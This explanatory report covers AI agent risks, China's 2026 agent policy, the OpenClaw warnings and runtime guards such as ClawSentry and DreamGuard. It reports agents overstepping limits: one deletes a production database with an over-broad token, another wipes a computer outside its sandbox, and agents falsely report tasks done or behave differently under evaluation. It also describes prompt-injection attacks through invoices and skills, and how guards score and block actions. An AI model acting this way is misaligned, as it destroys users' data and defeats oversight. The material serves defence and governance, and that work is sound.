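# Identifying, warning of and intercepting risks from AI agents, with human review

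## What can go wrong with AI agents and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, but an agent can send emails, change files or move money itself, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone sees them. Companies already use agents to write software, serve customers and handle payments. Using them safely depends on noticing failures early, stopping harmful actions before they take effect, and limiting the damage from any that are not stopped.

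Definitions of an agent vary a little. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, emphasizes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

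### One invoice, from instruction to payment

Suppose a clerk at a small manufacturer tells an agent to pay the supplier invoices that came in this week. The agent searches the inbox, opens an invoice for €4,200 of steel brackets and compares it with the purchase order. The two match, so it requests a payment. This request is a tool call. *PlanGuard* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, models a tool call as the name of a tool plus the values to fill in. Here the tool is the payment software, and the values are the supplier, the amount and the bank account.

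The model cannot reach the bank on its own. It acts through the harness, the software that gives it tools, passes on its requests and can refuse them. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes in the term everything through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. In the invoice task, the harness receives the tool call and applies any rules the company has set. The money moves only after the harness forwards the call to the payment software, and the harness then returns the result to the model.

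An agent can report that it has paid when no payment has gone through. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end its run by saying the flight is booked although the database contains no reservation. Anyone trying to catch harm therefore has to check the agent's tool calls and their effects rather than rely on its own account.

### Four sources of harm

The simplest risk is a malicious user. An employee outside the finance team tells the agent to pay a supplier that does not exist, and the payment goes through because the agent has permission to make it, even though the employee does not. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an insider who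 asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

Prompt injection can happen even when the user is honest. For example, an outsider can plant text in an invoice that tells the agent to pay into a different account, and the clerk using the agent never sees it. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concedes that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. Each extra tool, and each extra step that reads outside material, gives an attacker another way to reach the agent.

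Components can also fail, by accident or by design. Suppose the company has added a tool that looks up suppliers' bank details. The tool might also secretly send data elsewhere, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) studies tools that hide such behaviour behind a harmless interface. Approving a tool once is not enough because, as Anthropic points out, the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change it afterwards. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool attached to a procurement agent and gains the agent's power to approve payments. Every action is logged under the trusted agent's name, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

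An agent can cause harm even when there is no attacker and nothing malfunctions. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from last month and all emails from one person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Anthropic argues that existing NIST frameworks have no category for failures in which nothing malfunctions. NIST was at least aware of the risk, since its request for comments in the Federal Register (2026) already listed uncompromised models that cause harm, alongside data attacks and deliberate backdoors.

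AI agents have already taken harmful actions without being told to. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that three months earlier a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem, found an access token on the user's machine and treated deletion as a reasonable step. The token gave it access to the customer's whole account, far more than the job required.

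*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes agents that are "benign but fallible" and traces the danger to their having more authority than the task needs. Finance departments have long guarded against this by having different people register a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can undo this separation by putting all three steps under one identity. Whoever or whatever misdirects the agent can then use it to carry out all three.

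### The stages of defence

A company can stop the bad payment, or limit it, at several points. Each depends on different information.

| Stage | In the invoice task | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Identification before deployment | Testers feed the agent forged invoices and list everything it can reach | The agent's tools and permissions, and the worst use of each |
| Early warning | A supplier's bank details change just before a large payment, and the finance manager gets an alert | What normal activity looks like, and who has the power to act |
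| Automated check | Software compares the proposed payment with the purchase order | The exact tool call, the user's instruction and the company's rules |
| Human review | The manager reads the amount, recipient and account | What a yes will set in motion, where the request came from and whether anyone can undo it |
| Interception | The harness refuses to forward the payment | The verdict, before the call leaves |
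| Containment | Technicians revoke the agent's access and freeze its other payments | Which accounts, keys and other agents the failure has touched |
| Recovery | The bank recalls the money and staff correct the ledger | How things stood before the action |

Testing comes first but is not enough on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, observes that testing may miss behaviour that appears only under other conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

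The checks and reviews in the middle of the table produce only a judgement. Interception enforces that judgement, and it works only if the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint. At Railway, the protections were in the dashboard, where a person deleting data had to confirm and could change their mind. The agent called an older programming interface directly, so none of those protections applied.

Recovery also needs preparation, so *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save a copy of whatever an action is about to overwrite or delete. Records help only if the agent cannot alter them, so the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to keep agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. After recovery, *AIR* (2026), an incident-response system for agents, adds a rule to the automated check to block the same failure next time.

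### The timing condition

All of this has to happen fast enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a possible sequence for intervention: detect, understand, decide, intervene. Full understanding can wait, since an automatic limit may act on a warning sign before anyone knows the cause. Three delays remain, and together they must be shorter than the time the harm takes to become permanent:

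time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a condition of this form for an agent under imperfect monitoring, merging deciding and acting into a single reaction delay. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. In their model, the expected detection delay grows in proportion to log(1/α) divided by I, where α is the level of false alarms the operator will tolerate and I is the rate at which the monitors' readings provide information about a violation. Lowering α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lengthens the delay by half, and halving I doubles it.

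As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent deletes a database in 2 seconds. An alert fires after 30 seconds, the engineer on call takes 10 minutes to read it and decide what to do, and cutting off the agent takes another minute. The response takes eleven and a half minutes in total, and no amount of staff training would make it fast enough to prevent the deletion. If the host keeps deleted data for 48 hours, the same response leaves almost two days to restore it. But the data is still lost if the deletion happens at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody opens the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

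Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface that the agent used deleted immediately. Abdelwahab reports that the company has since extended the 48-hour window to that interface and recovered the customer's data. The OECD's entry, whose summary is AI-generated, lists significant data loss, but this appears to be out of date given the recovery. It also records a 30-hour outage, which recovering the data could not undo.

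A slow data leak allows more time to respond, but staff can still stop it too late. Suppose a compromised tool sends out 200 customer records an hour, and the company regards 5,000 lost records as serious harm, a point the leak reaches in 25 hours. Staff review the logs once a day, need three hours to decide what to do and take half an hour to shut the tool off. If the leak starts midway between reviews, they stop it after 15.5 hours, with 3,100 records lost. If it starts just after a review, they stop it after 27.5 hours, with 5,500 lost. Hourly checks would reduce the worst case to 4.5 hours and 900 records. Leaked records can't be recovered, however, so the 25-hour limit reflects how much loss the company will accept. A leak slow enough to resemble ordinary traffic also takes longer to spot.

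Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, monitoring cannot reduce the chance of an action that is both instant and irreversible. If catastrophic actions of this kind occur at an average rate λ, the probability of at least one over a period T is 1 − e^(−λT), regardless of the number of monitors. At a hypothetical rate of one per 1,000 days, the probability over a year is about 31%. Halving the rate, for instance by removing dangerous permissions from the agent, lowers it to about 17%.

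The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This assumption is sound for software that watches and then reacts, but not for a harness that holds every payment until a check has cleared it. In practice, a check or a delay should come before any irreversible action.

Delays are easiest to add inside a company's own systems. *Parallax* acknowledges that saved copies cannot undo a sent email or a request to an outside service, and calls for human approval before such irreversible actions. The invoice agent could place payments in a queue that the bank processes the next afternoon. Until then, someone could cancel a wrong payment with one click.

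### Approving and watching

People can oversee an agent by approving its actions in advance or by monitoring it and stepping in. An action that needs approval waits for the person's answer, but someone monitoring the agent has to step in before the action takes effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list both as control points, together with audits and reversal afterwards, and warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

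If the invoice agent makes 40 tool calls per invoice and each approval takes a minute, the clerk spends 40 minutes on an invoice that would have taken five by hand. For this reason, Anthropic argues that people should set direction, review results and intervene when something goes wrong, without approving each intermediate step. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in their autonomy, but it also reports in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, which is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. In one of its products, the user instead approves a whole plan in advance and can interrupt the agent while it carries out the plan.

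The agencies want high-impact actions to require prior approval, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. For the invoice task, the agent could have free access to the inbox and purchase orders but need one approval covering the exact amount, recipient and account. An approval of "this week's invoices" would let a changed account number through. Automated checks can reduce how much a person has to review, but when harmful actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each real one.

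### When one failure becomes many

A systemic failure reaches many systems, through links between them or through a component they share. Both routes can start from the same invoice.

Failures can spread along links between agents when each trusts the one before it. For example, a payment agent accepts a false supplier record from a purchasing agent, and a forecasting agent then builds next month's budget on the payment. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the expected number of failures depends on η, the average number of further failures each failure causes. If η is below one, each original failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − η) failures, including the original, or two when η is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If η is one or above, the expected total has no limit. Dividing the agents into groups that cannot affect each other lowers η, and in the model's simplest case two equal groups halve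 it.

The second route needs no contact between the agents. Suppose 500 companies use the same invoice-reading tool and an update makes it misread decimal commas. All 500 may overpay the same morning, even if their agents are kept separate. Adding more companies would not spread the risk, because they would depend on the same tool. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, or less dependence on the shared component, lowers this part of the risk. Their numbers are illustrative, and they do not settle how to estimate the real ones. They also describe a case that blurs the distinction between the two routes, in which agents built on different models may still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress.

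## China's 2026 policy on agents and its warnings about OpenClaw

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a national policy on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. One of its aims is to prevent systemic risks. The agencies are the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

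The agencies want agents to be both safer and more widely used. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists 19 areas of use across research, industry, consumption, public well-being and social governance. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also cites a target, set in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, for adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027.

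By May, Chinese authorities had already spent three months warning the public about one agent in particular, OpenClaw.

### Provision 10

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the whole policy into English. To prevent systemic security risks, the agencies call in provision 10 for "regularized risk identification, early warning, and intervention mechanisms" and for stronger "human-machine collaborative review, interception, and blocking capabilities". "Regularized" implies that the checks continue while an agent is in use, so a single test before launch would not be enough.

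The second phrase can be read in two ways in English. People and software might review an action together and leave the blocking to software, or they might do all three jointly. The difference matters when an agent acts quickly, because a person could have blocked the nine-second deletion at PocketOS only if the system had held it until they answered.

"Prevent" may also suggest more certainty than the agencies intended. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, prints the policy's opening principles in Chinese and English, and translates the verb 防范 there as "guarding against" systemic risks. The bilingual text of provision 2 also calls for tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour, while provision 10 leaves out recovery.

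The agencies do not define a systemic risk. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis of the policy, gives a medical example of a cascading failure. Someone corrupts a medical knowledge base, a treatment agent changes a prescription because of it, and a care-coordination agent spreads the wrong plan to many patients. 经济日报's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), a report on an internet security conference, includes a warning from Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, that one hidden weakness could quickly set off a chain reaction across networks and industries.

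### Which decisions need a person

Provision 6 divides decisions into three classes: decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. In the invoice task, a company might let only the clerk change a supplier's bank details, require authorisation for each payment, and let the agent search the inbox freely. The agencies call for clear boundaries between the classes but do not specify them.

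Users must also keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously, and the final say over it. They can exercise that final say over an irreversible action only before the agent acts, so a company that takes the provision seriously would have to move such actions out of the autonomous class or delay them until the user has had a chance to object.

The lawyers suggest one way to draw the boundaries in the second part of their analysis, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*. They sort a company's agents into four levels:

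- L1 agents only read, for example to summarise internal documents.
- L2 agents prepare drafts, such as emails or work orders, and a person submits them.
- L3 agents use several internal systems or handle sensitive data.
- L4 agents can seriously affect money, legal rights, safety or consumers, for example by making payments, granting credit or changing live systems.

The lawyers then match the amount of human review to the risk. Staff would spot-check low-risk work afterwards and confirm medium-risk work at key points. High-risk or irreversible actions would need prior approval, review by two people, or a person to carry them out. The lawyers also want companies to audit these approvals, because employees may come to trust the system and click "confirm" mechanically.

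Some decisions may belong in the user-only class however well the agent performs. 孟 and 刘 (2026) wrote *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to agents in courts, for a group that included the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court. They accept agents for repetitive work such as serving documents and entering data, but want them to remain auxiliary because they worry that core judicial powers could pass to the software while judges keep them only in name.

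*智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (徐, 2026) describes joint review at Beijing's Tiantan Hospital, where an agent drafts reports on brain scans and doctors check and correct them. The hospital produces 400 to 500 of these reports a day. Reading a scan by hand takes 15 to 20 minutes, while the agent writes its draft in under a minute. The drafts have an overall accuracy of nearly 90%. If that means one draft in ten contains an error, the doctors have 40 to 50 faulty drafts to catch each day.

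At that volume, the time needed for checking is a constraint. Reading every scan by hand would take 100 to 167 hours of doctors' time a day. If doctors spent an illustrative five minutes on each draft, checking would take 33 to 42 hours a day. If they reread every scan as carefully as before, most of the saving would disappear. The hospital's radiology head says the agent has made the work much more efficient, but the article has no figures on how long the checks take or how many errors they miss.

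### Warnings about shared components

An agent's supply chain includes its model, add-ons, outside tools, data sources and update channels. Many companies may share any of these components. The Mondaq lawyers describe a counterfeit email tool that works normally but secretly sends an attacker a copy of every message.

In provision 9, the agencies propose to share information about such problems and publish alerts promptly. They also call for tighter security around access to models, programming interfaces and extension tools.

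Sharing could make detection much faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 companies use the counterfeit tool and each has a 1% chance per day of noticing the problem. A company on its own would take 100 days on average to notice. If the companies' chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices on the first day is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A good warning system would then alert the other 499 within hours.

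A company can act on an alert only if it knows it has the component, so the lawyers advise companies to keep an inventory of their agents and the tools attached to each. They also advise locking each tool to the version the company has checked, so that a supplier can't silently replace it, and having a way to switch a component off in an emergency. But a false alert could make hundreds of companies switch off a tool that works, so whoever sends the alerts needs to verify reports quickly.

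The agencies have only promised to "explore" this system. They do not require companies to report bad components, and they do not name an organisation to receive the reports.

### Tiers and testing

Under Provision 11, the rules depend on where a company uses an agent and how much harm the agent could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators will decide which uses to permit. They can also require companies to file their agents with the authorities, test them and recall defective ones. For entertainment, office work and other lower-risk uses, the agencies rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry groups to enforce standards.

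An agent's sector may not show how much harm it can do. An office agent that only summarises meetings is low-risk, but giving it access to payroll and the company's bank account would change that. Regulators can take this into account, because provision 11 mentions potential impact as well as the application. The lawyers' four levels address it more directly, since they are based on what the agent can access.

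Provision 12 encourages a market in monitoring, warnings, testing and certification, with third parties testing agents and recognising one another's results. Part of this market already exists. 经济参考报's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) describes a monitoring platform from the safety organisation 安远AI that tracks more than 80 models from 16 companies. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Such a service can provide a warning when a model has acquired a dangerous ability, but someone still has to inspect a company's own installation to find out whether its agent has a password it doesn't need or a control panel open to the internet.

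### What is binding and what is missing

The Opinions are a policy document, as the Mondaq lawyers note, and contain no effective date, deadlines or penalties. Existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply, so an operator can be liable if its agent leaks customer records. Filing, testing and recalls are compulsory only where a law, regulation or mandatory standard requires them. The agencies support writing mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. Much of the rest only encourages measures such as industry codes and voluntary credit ratings for companies that make or distribute agents.

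More binding law may follow. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

For now, the main gaps concern who does what, and how fast:

| Step | What the Opinions call for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Tools that detect abnormal behaviour, and third-party tests | Which events count as a risk, and how often to check |
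| Early warning | Shared information and prompt public alerts | Who must report, to whom, and within how many hours |
| Review | People and machines working together | Who reviews, what training they need and which actions they must see |
| Interception and blocking | Built-in rules, guardrails and blocking tools | Who may stop an agent, and the longest acceptable delay |
| Recovery | Tools for recovery, and recalls in sensitive sectors | Who restores the damage and who pays |

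Some vagueness is reasonable because the document covers both power grids and shopping assistants, and no single time limit would suit both. But the timing condition for preventing irreversible harm needs specific times for detection, decision and action, which sector regulators or companies will have to supply.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. People run it on their own computer or a rented server, connect it to a chat app and give it access to files, email and other accounts. They can extend it with "skills", add-ons that anyone can write and publish.

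OpenClaw quickly became popular in January 2026. Late that month, security researchers reported that strangers could reach the control panels of some installations over the internet. By early February, researchers had also disclosed a serious vulnerability and found hundreds of malicious skills in the public registry.

On 5 February, within about two weeks of the first reports, China's industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw installations with default or careless settings were open to attack. It advised owners to check whether outsiders could reach theirs. On 10 March CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre, published a broader warning that also covered prompt injection, accidental deletion and malicious add-ons. The next day Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest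 banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

Two weeks is fast for a government notice, but an attacker can use an open control panel on the day it appears. Researchers had published the problem before the February alert, so attackers could have learned of it first. CNCERT's broader warning followed 33 days later, when malicious skills had been public knowledge for over a month.

The alerts were also more likely to reach a bank's security staff, who read such notices as part of their job, than someone who installed OpenClaw at home. An order not to install the software is more reliable than an alert where an employer controls the computers, since it doesn't depend on each user understanding the risk, but it has no effect on an employee's own phone. Xinhua illustrated its report on the May policy with a photo of OpenClaw running on a phone in Huzhou, taken the day after CNCERT's warning.

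The alerts alone cannot show whether exposure fell. Comparing internet scans from before and after an alert can also mislead if the software is spreading fast. Suppose 1,000 installations are open when an alert appears. Over the next month, 400 owners close theirs, while 600 new users install the agent with the same unsafe settings. The second scan finds 1,200 open installations, a 20% rise in exposure, even though the alert helped 400 people. To measure both effects, researchers would have to follow the original 1,000 installations and count the new ones separately.

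A scan would also miss malicious skills, which can do harm even on a computer that outsiders can't reach. Warnings about each of the three problems need to come from a different source. A hosting company can contact customers whose control panels are open, the software can notify users of a vulnerable version, and the registry can trace who downloaded a malicious skill if it keeps records. Removing the skill from the registry protects future users but does not delete copies already downloaded.

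Unsafe default settings are a shared component too. If the developers change the default so that new installations accept connections only from the owner's computer, they protect every later user, including those who never read an alert. In the example, this would have prevented all 600 new exposures.

Neither the Opinions nor the official Q&A mentions OpenClaw. In the Q&A, the official names phone assistants, device managers and cloud agents as examples of the products behind the policy. The order of events makes it plausible that OpenClaw influenced the drafting, and the provisions on extension tools and supply-chain alerts closely match its problems, but neither fact proves that it did.

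### Standards and rules after May

China published its first national standards on connections between agents in June 2026. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026) gives their number as GB/Z 185—2026. The prefix GB/Z marks them as voluntary guidance for companies. The seven standards cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools.

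A verified identity can speed up containment. If a purchasing agent starts sending false supplier records, the companies that receive them can see which agent is responsible, block it and contact its operator. But a verified identity is weak evidence that an action is legitimate, since a hijacked agent still presents its own valid identity.

Investigators also need records of what the agent did. In July, a standards official said that standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them were still to come (quoted in 周, 2026, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*). Tracing a failure through several companies' systems is harder without a common format for audit records.

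Chinese bodies also issued more general guidance. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a guide on 1 July for people and organisations that use agents. The guide covers initial assessment, deployment, operation and shutdown. Shutdown is easy to neglect, but an agent that nobody uses any more may still hold working passwords. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework followed on 14 September, according to a list of policies by zh-ai-community. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that an earlier version was not binding and left sector regulators to adapt its risk grades to their own fields.

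The industry ministry went further on 6 November with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reports that it provides for risk assessments and improved testing before devices may connect to the network. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* adds several concrete duties:

- Manufacturers must verify during network-access testing that the agent and the device work together properly.
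- Companies must assess the risk of fraud and test the device's anti-fraud abilities in advance.
- Companies that send out an agent upgrade over the air must give the ministry a plan stating its timing, scale, users, purpose and data protections, and report back afterwards.
- An agent may not force its way into another company's app unless that app's developer has agreed by electronic signature.

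The rule on upgrades directly addresses the risk from a shared component, since one faulty update could reach millions of phones overnight. If a manufacturer with 20 million phones sends an upgrade to 1% of them first and waits a day, a fault that appears within that day affects 200,000 phones rather than all 20 million. The full service can begin only after experts have assessed the upgrade and the company has sought comments. These steps make a bad upgrade less likely but could delay an urgent security fix, and neither news report mentions a faster route for one.

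The rule on apps gives outside developers some control over which agents can act inside their products. A bank could refuse to let a phone's agent operate its payment app, or it could agree but require the customer to confirm each transfer in the app. The bank could not tell from the agreement alone whether the customer or an injected instruction had started a request.

Later in November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and a government research institute, launched a voluntary convention on agents. *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026) reports that they promise to monitor agents in operation and to use circuit breakers, which cut an agent off when it behaves abnormally. They will also "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, and will share risk information and respond to incidents together. This is close to the supply-chain warning system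 in provision 9, and some of the members are large enough to make it useful. A Tencent executive told the newspaper that Tencent's approach includes automatically blocking high-risk operations, logging every tool call and keeping a way to restore lost data. Because the convention is voluntary, a company that hides an incident may lose its partners' trust, but breaking the promise is not itself illegal.

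### Deploying while governing

Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The Tsinghua University professor Xue Lan makes an economic case for it in 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展*, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, steer their money toward compliant products and build the trust that wide use requires. There is also a practical argument that designers cannot foresee every way people will use an agent, and that small deployments where mistakes do little harm reveal failures that laboratory tests would miss. This fits the policy's principles, under which developers should start with easier uses and proceed step by step.

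Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts also think fears of an agent escaping all control are exaggerated. They argue that such stories assume the agent has unlimited resources and permissions, while people can always limit its computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. This is a good argument for hard limits outside the model. For example, if a bank limits a payment agent to €5,000 a day, the agent cannot lose more than that in a day.

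However, the argument depends on the limits working. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) describes how a student of the Tsinghua professor Xu Ke asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. The student had told the agent to stay in the sandbox, but evidently nothing prevented it from acting elsewhere. Wei Tao, the chief security technology officer at Ant Group, points out in the same article that natural language is too ambiguous to define an agent's limits precisely. Both observations suggest that limits belong in the harness or the outside system, where the agent cannot reinterpret them.

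Critics can also object that if deployment runs ahead of the tools for blocking attacks, people will use agents at scale while those tools are weakest. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told the *Economic Daily* that responding to attacks one by one will always be slightly too slow against groups of attacking agents. He wants warnings before an attack and blocking during it. Li Zhongrui, a security researcher interviewed in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (胡 and 秦, 2026), notes that agents now carry out many steps in a row with nobody checking each one.

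A week before the Chinese policy, Australia, the United States and other governments took a more cautious approach, advising companies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Chinese agencies treat sensitive sectors more strictly than others but still promote agents in hospitals, courts and power grids.

Governing along the way can work if the rules take effect before the most dangerous uses begin. The November notice put specific duties on phone makers within six months of a general policy, which is evidence that rules can follow quickly. But while the target of more than 70% adoption is set for 2027, the Opinions give no deadline for companies to be able to detect a harmful action, reach a reviewer or stop an agent.

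## Automated checks before an agent acts

Some actions, like the deletion at PocketOS, finish before a person can react, so software has to check them before they start. The Chinese policy calls for such software but sets no standard for how well it must work.

A runtime guard is software that evaluates an agent's proposed action before it runs, then allows, holds or blocks it. Researchers usually report a guard's detection rate, which is the share of harmful actions it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. Either rate is easy to improve at the expense of the other. For example, a guard that blocks every action catches all the harmful ones but also prevents the agent from doing any work.

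Two guards from August 2026 handle this trade-off differently. ClawSentry decides easy cases with fixed rules and sends doubtful ones to slower, more careful review. DreamGuard runs one fast model on every action and forecasts where the agent is heading.

### ClawSentry

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that works with four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, alongside any permission checks those products already have. Its first check runs when an agent is about to use a skill for the first time. Fixed rules search the skill's whole package for problems such as code that does more than the skill declares. If the rules leave doubt, a model also reads the files, but it cannot overturn a serious finding by the rules. Any change to the package triggers a new review, so a supplier can't swap in different code after approval.

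Each action then passes through up to three tiers:

1. **Fixed rules.** The software works out what the action would do and to what, and gives it a risk score without calling a model. It clears simple cases, such as reading an ordinary project file, and flags obvious dangers, such as a powerful command aimed at stored passwords.
2. **Patterns and a quick judgement.** The guard compares the action with 25 known attack patterns and makes a single call to a model. This tier can raise the risk freely, but can lower it only with a clearance for that specific action.
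3. **Contextual review.** A model investigates over several turns and can read the agent's workspace, its earlier actions and the session's risk record. It has no power to write files, run commands or use the network, so an attacker who deceives it cannot act through it.

If an action needs contextual review, the guard does not release it without a valid clearance, even when the reviewing model is unavailable. The verdict can be allow, defer or block, and a deferred action waits for a person.

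The risk score combines several ratings. With the strict settings that the team used in its tests, the formula is:

base = 0.40 × (highest of tool, target and command danger) + 0.25 × session risk + 0.15 × distrust of the agent

score = base × (1 + 0.70 × signs of injection / 3)

Scores count as medium from 0.5, high from 1.2 and critical from 1.8. An action that touches a sensitive file, which rates 2, scores 0.8 if nothing else is suspicious, so it is medium. The same action scores 1.3 if the session already has a risk rating of 2, or 1.36 if there are instead strong signs of prompt injection, rated 3. Both scores are high. The score mainly decides how much review an action gets, since hard rules can settle a case whatever the score.

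ClawSentry also keeps a record of the effects it has denied during a session and compares each new action's effect with them. A guard that checks each call separately might stop an agent from deleting a folder with one tool but let it through when it tries another.

### How well ClawSentry works

The team tested ClawSentry on two public collections of attacks hidden in skills, using five combinations of coding tool and model. On the 155 cases of SkillsSafety, 33.5% to 49.7% of attacks succeeded without a guard, depending on the combination, and 9.1% to 15.0% succeeded with ClawSentry, a reduction of 63% to 79%. On the harder part of SkillInject, the other collection, the best result was a fall from 39.6% to 2.6%.

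The unguarded SkillsSafety figures come from the benchmark's own publication, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the gap. A smaller comparison on 60 cases avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues changed only the defence. Attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time with no guard, 57.1% with an open-source set of rules called claude-guardrails, and 8.6% with ClawSentry. The rules made almost no difference because they checked each tool call without using information about the skill behind it or earlier refusals.

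The guard's response to a suspicious skill also affects how many attacks succeed. In another 60-case test, the team changed only this response. When the guard refused to run the skill, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 24.6% when it let the skill run with a warning in its documentation. The warning was probably less effective because the agent also saw other instructions and could judge the skill to be harmless.

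The guard had little effect on clean tasks. Agents completed all 58 without it and 98.7% with it. The package check made more mistakes. In a test on 48 malicious and 53 clean packages, one reviewing model caught every malicious package but wrongly blocked four clean ones, a false positive rate of 7.5%. A second model caught 43 malicious packages and wrongly blocked three clean ones, a rate of 5.7%. The main tests used a different model from these two.

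These tests ran without human reviewers, so the team counted every deferred action as blocked. A reviewer could approve some of the harmless actions, but could also approve an attack, which would raise the attack success rate. People who study a guard can also find ways to evade it, and the tests didn't measure this because the attacks in both collections were created before anyone knew how ClawSentry works.

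Wang and colleagues counted reviews but did not measure delay or cost. Over 300 test runs, the first tier handled 8,310 events, the second reviewed 1,036 and the third 114. That makes 1,150 model reviews, 86% fewer than reviewing every event, not counting another 689 package reviews. If each model review took three seconds, an invented figure, the tiers would cut total waiting time from about seven hours to just under one. Every run contained an attack, so ordinary work might need fewer reviews.

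### DreamGuard

Many guards judge only how dangerous the current action looks. In *DreamGuard* (2026), Lin, Yu and colleagues argue that this misses risks that build up over several steps. Their guard takes the user's task, the history of actions and results, and the proposed action, and works as follows:

1. A small language model turns the text into lists of numbers.
2. A second network updates a running summary of the session. The summary has a fixed size, so a long history does not slow the guard down.
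3. From the summary and the proposed action, the network predicts the state that would follow.
4. It gives the predicted state two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for accumulated risk.
5. If the immediate score reaches a threshold, the guard blocks the action. If a combination of both scores reaches a second threshold, it holds the action. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

To teach the network about accumulated risk, the team labelled the steps leading up to a hazard as well as the hazard. The step just before the hazard got a target score of 1, the one before that about 0.51, and the one before that about 0.26.

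The team set the thresholds by running the guard on sessions known to be safe and recording the highest score in each. For example, with 99 safe sessions and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest of those scores.

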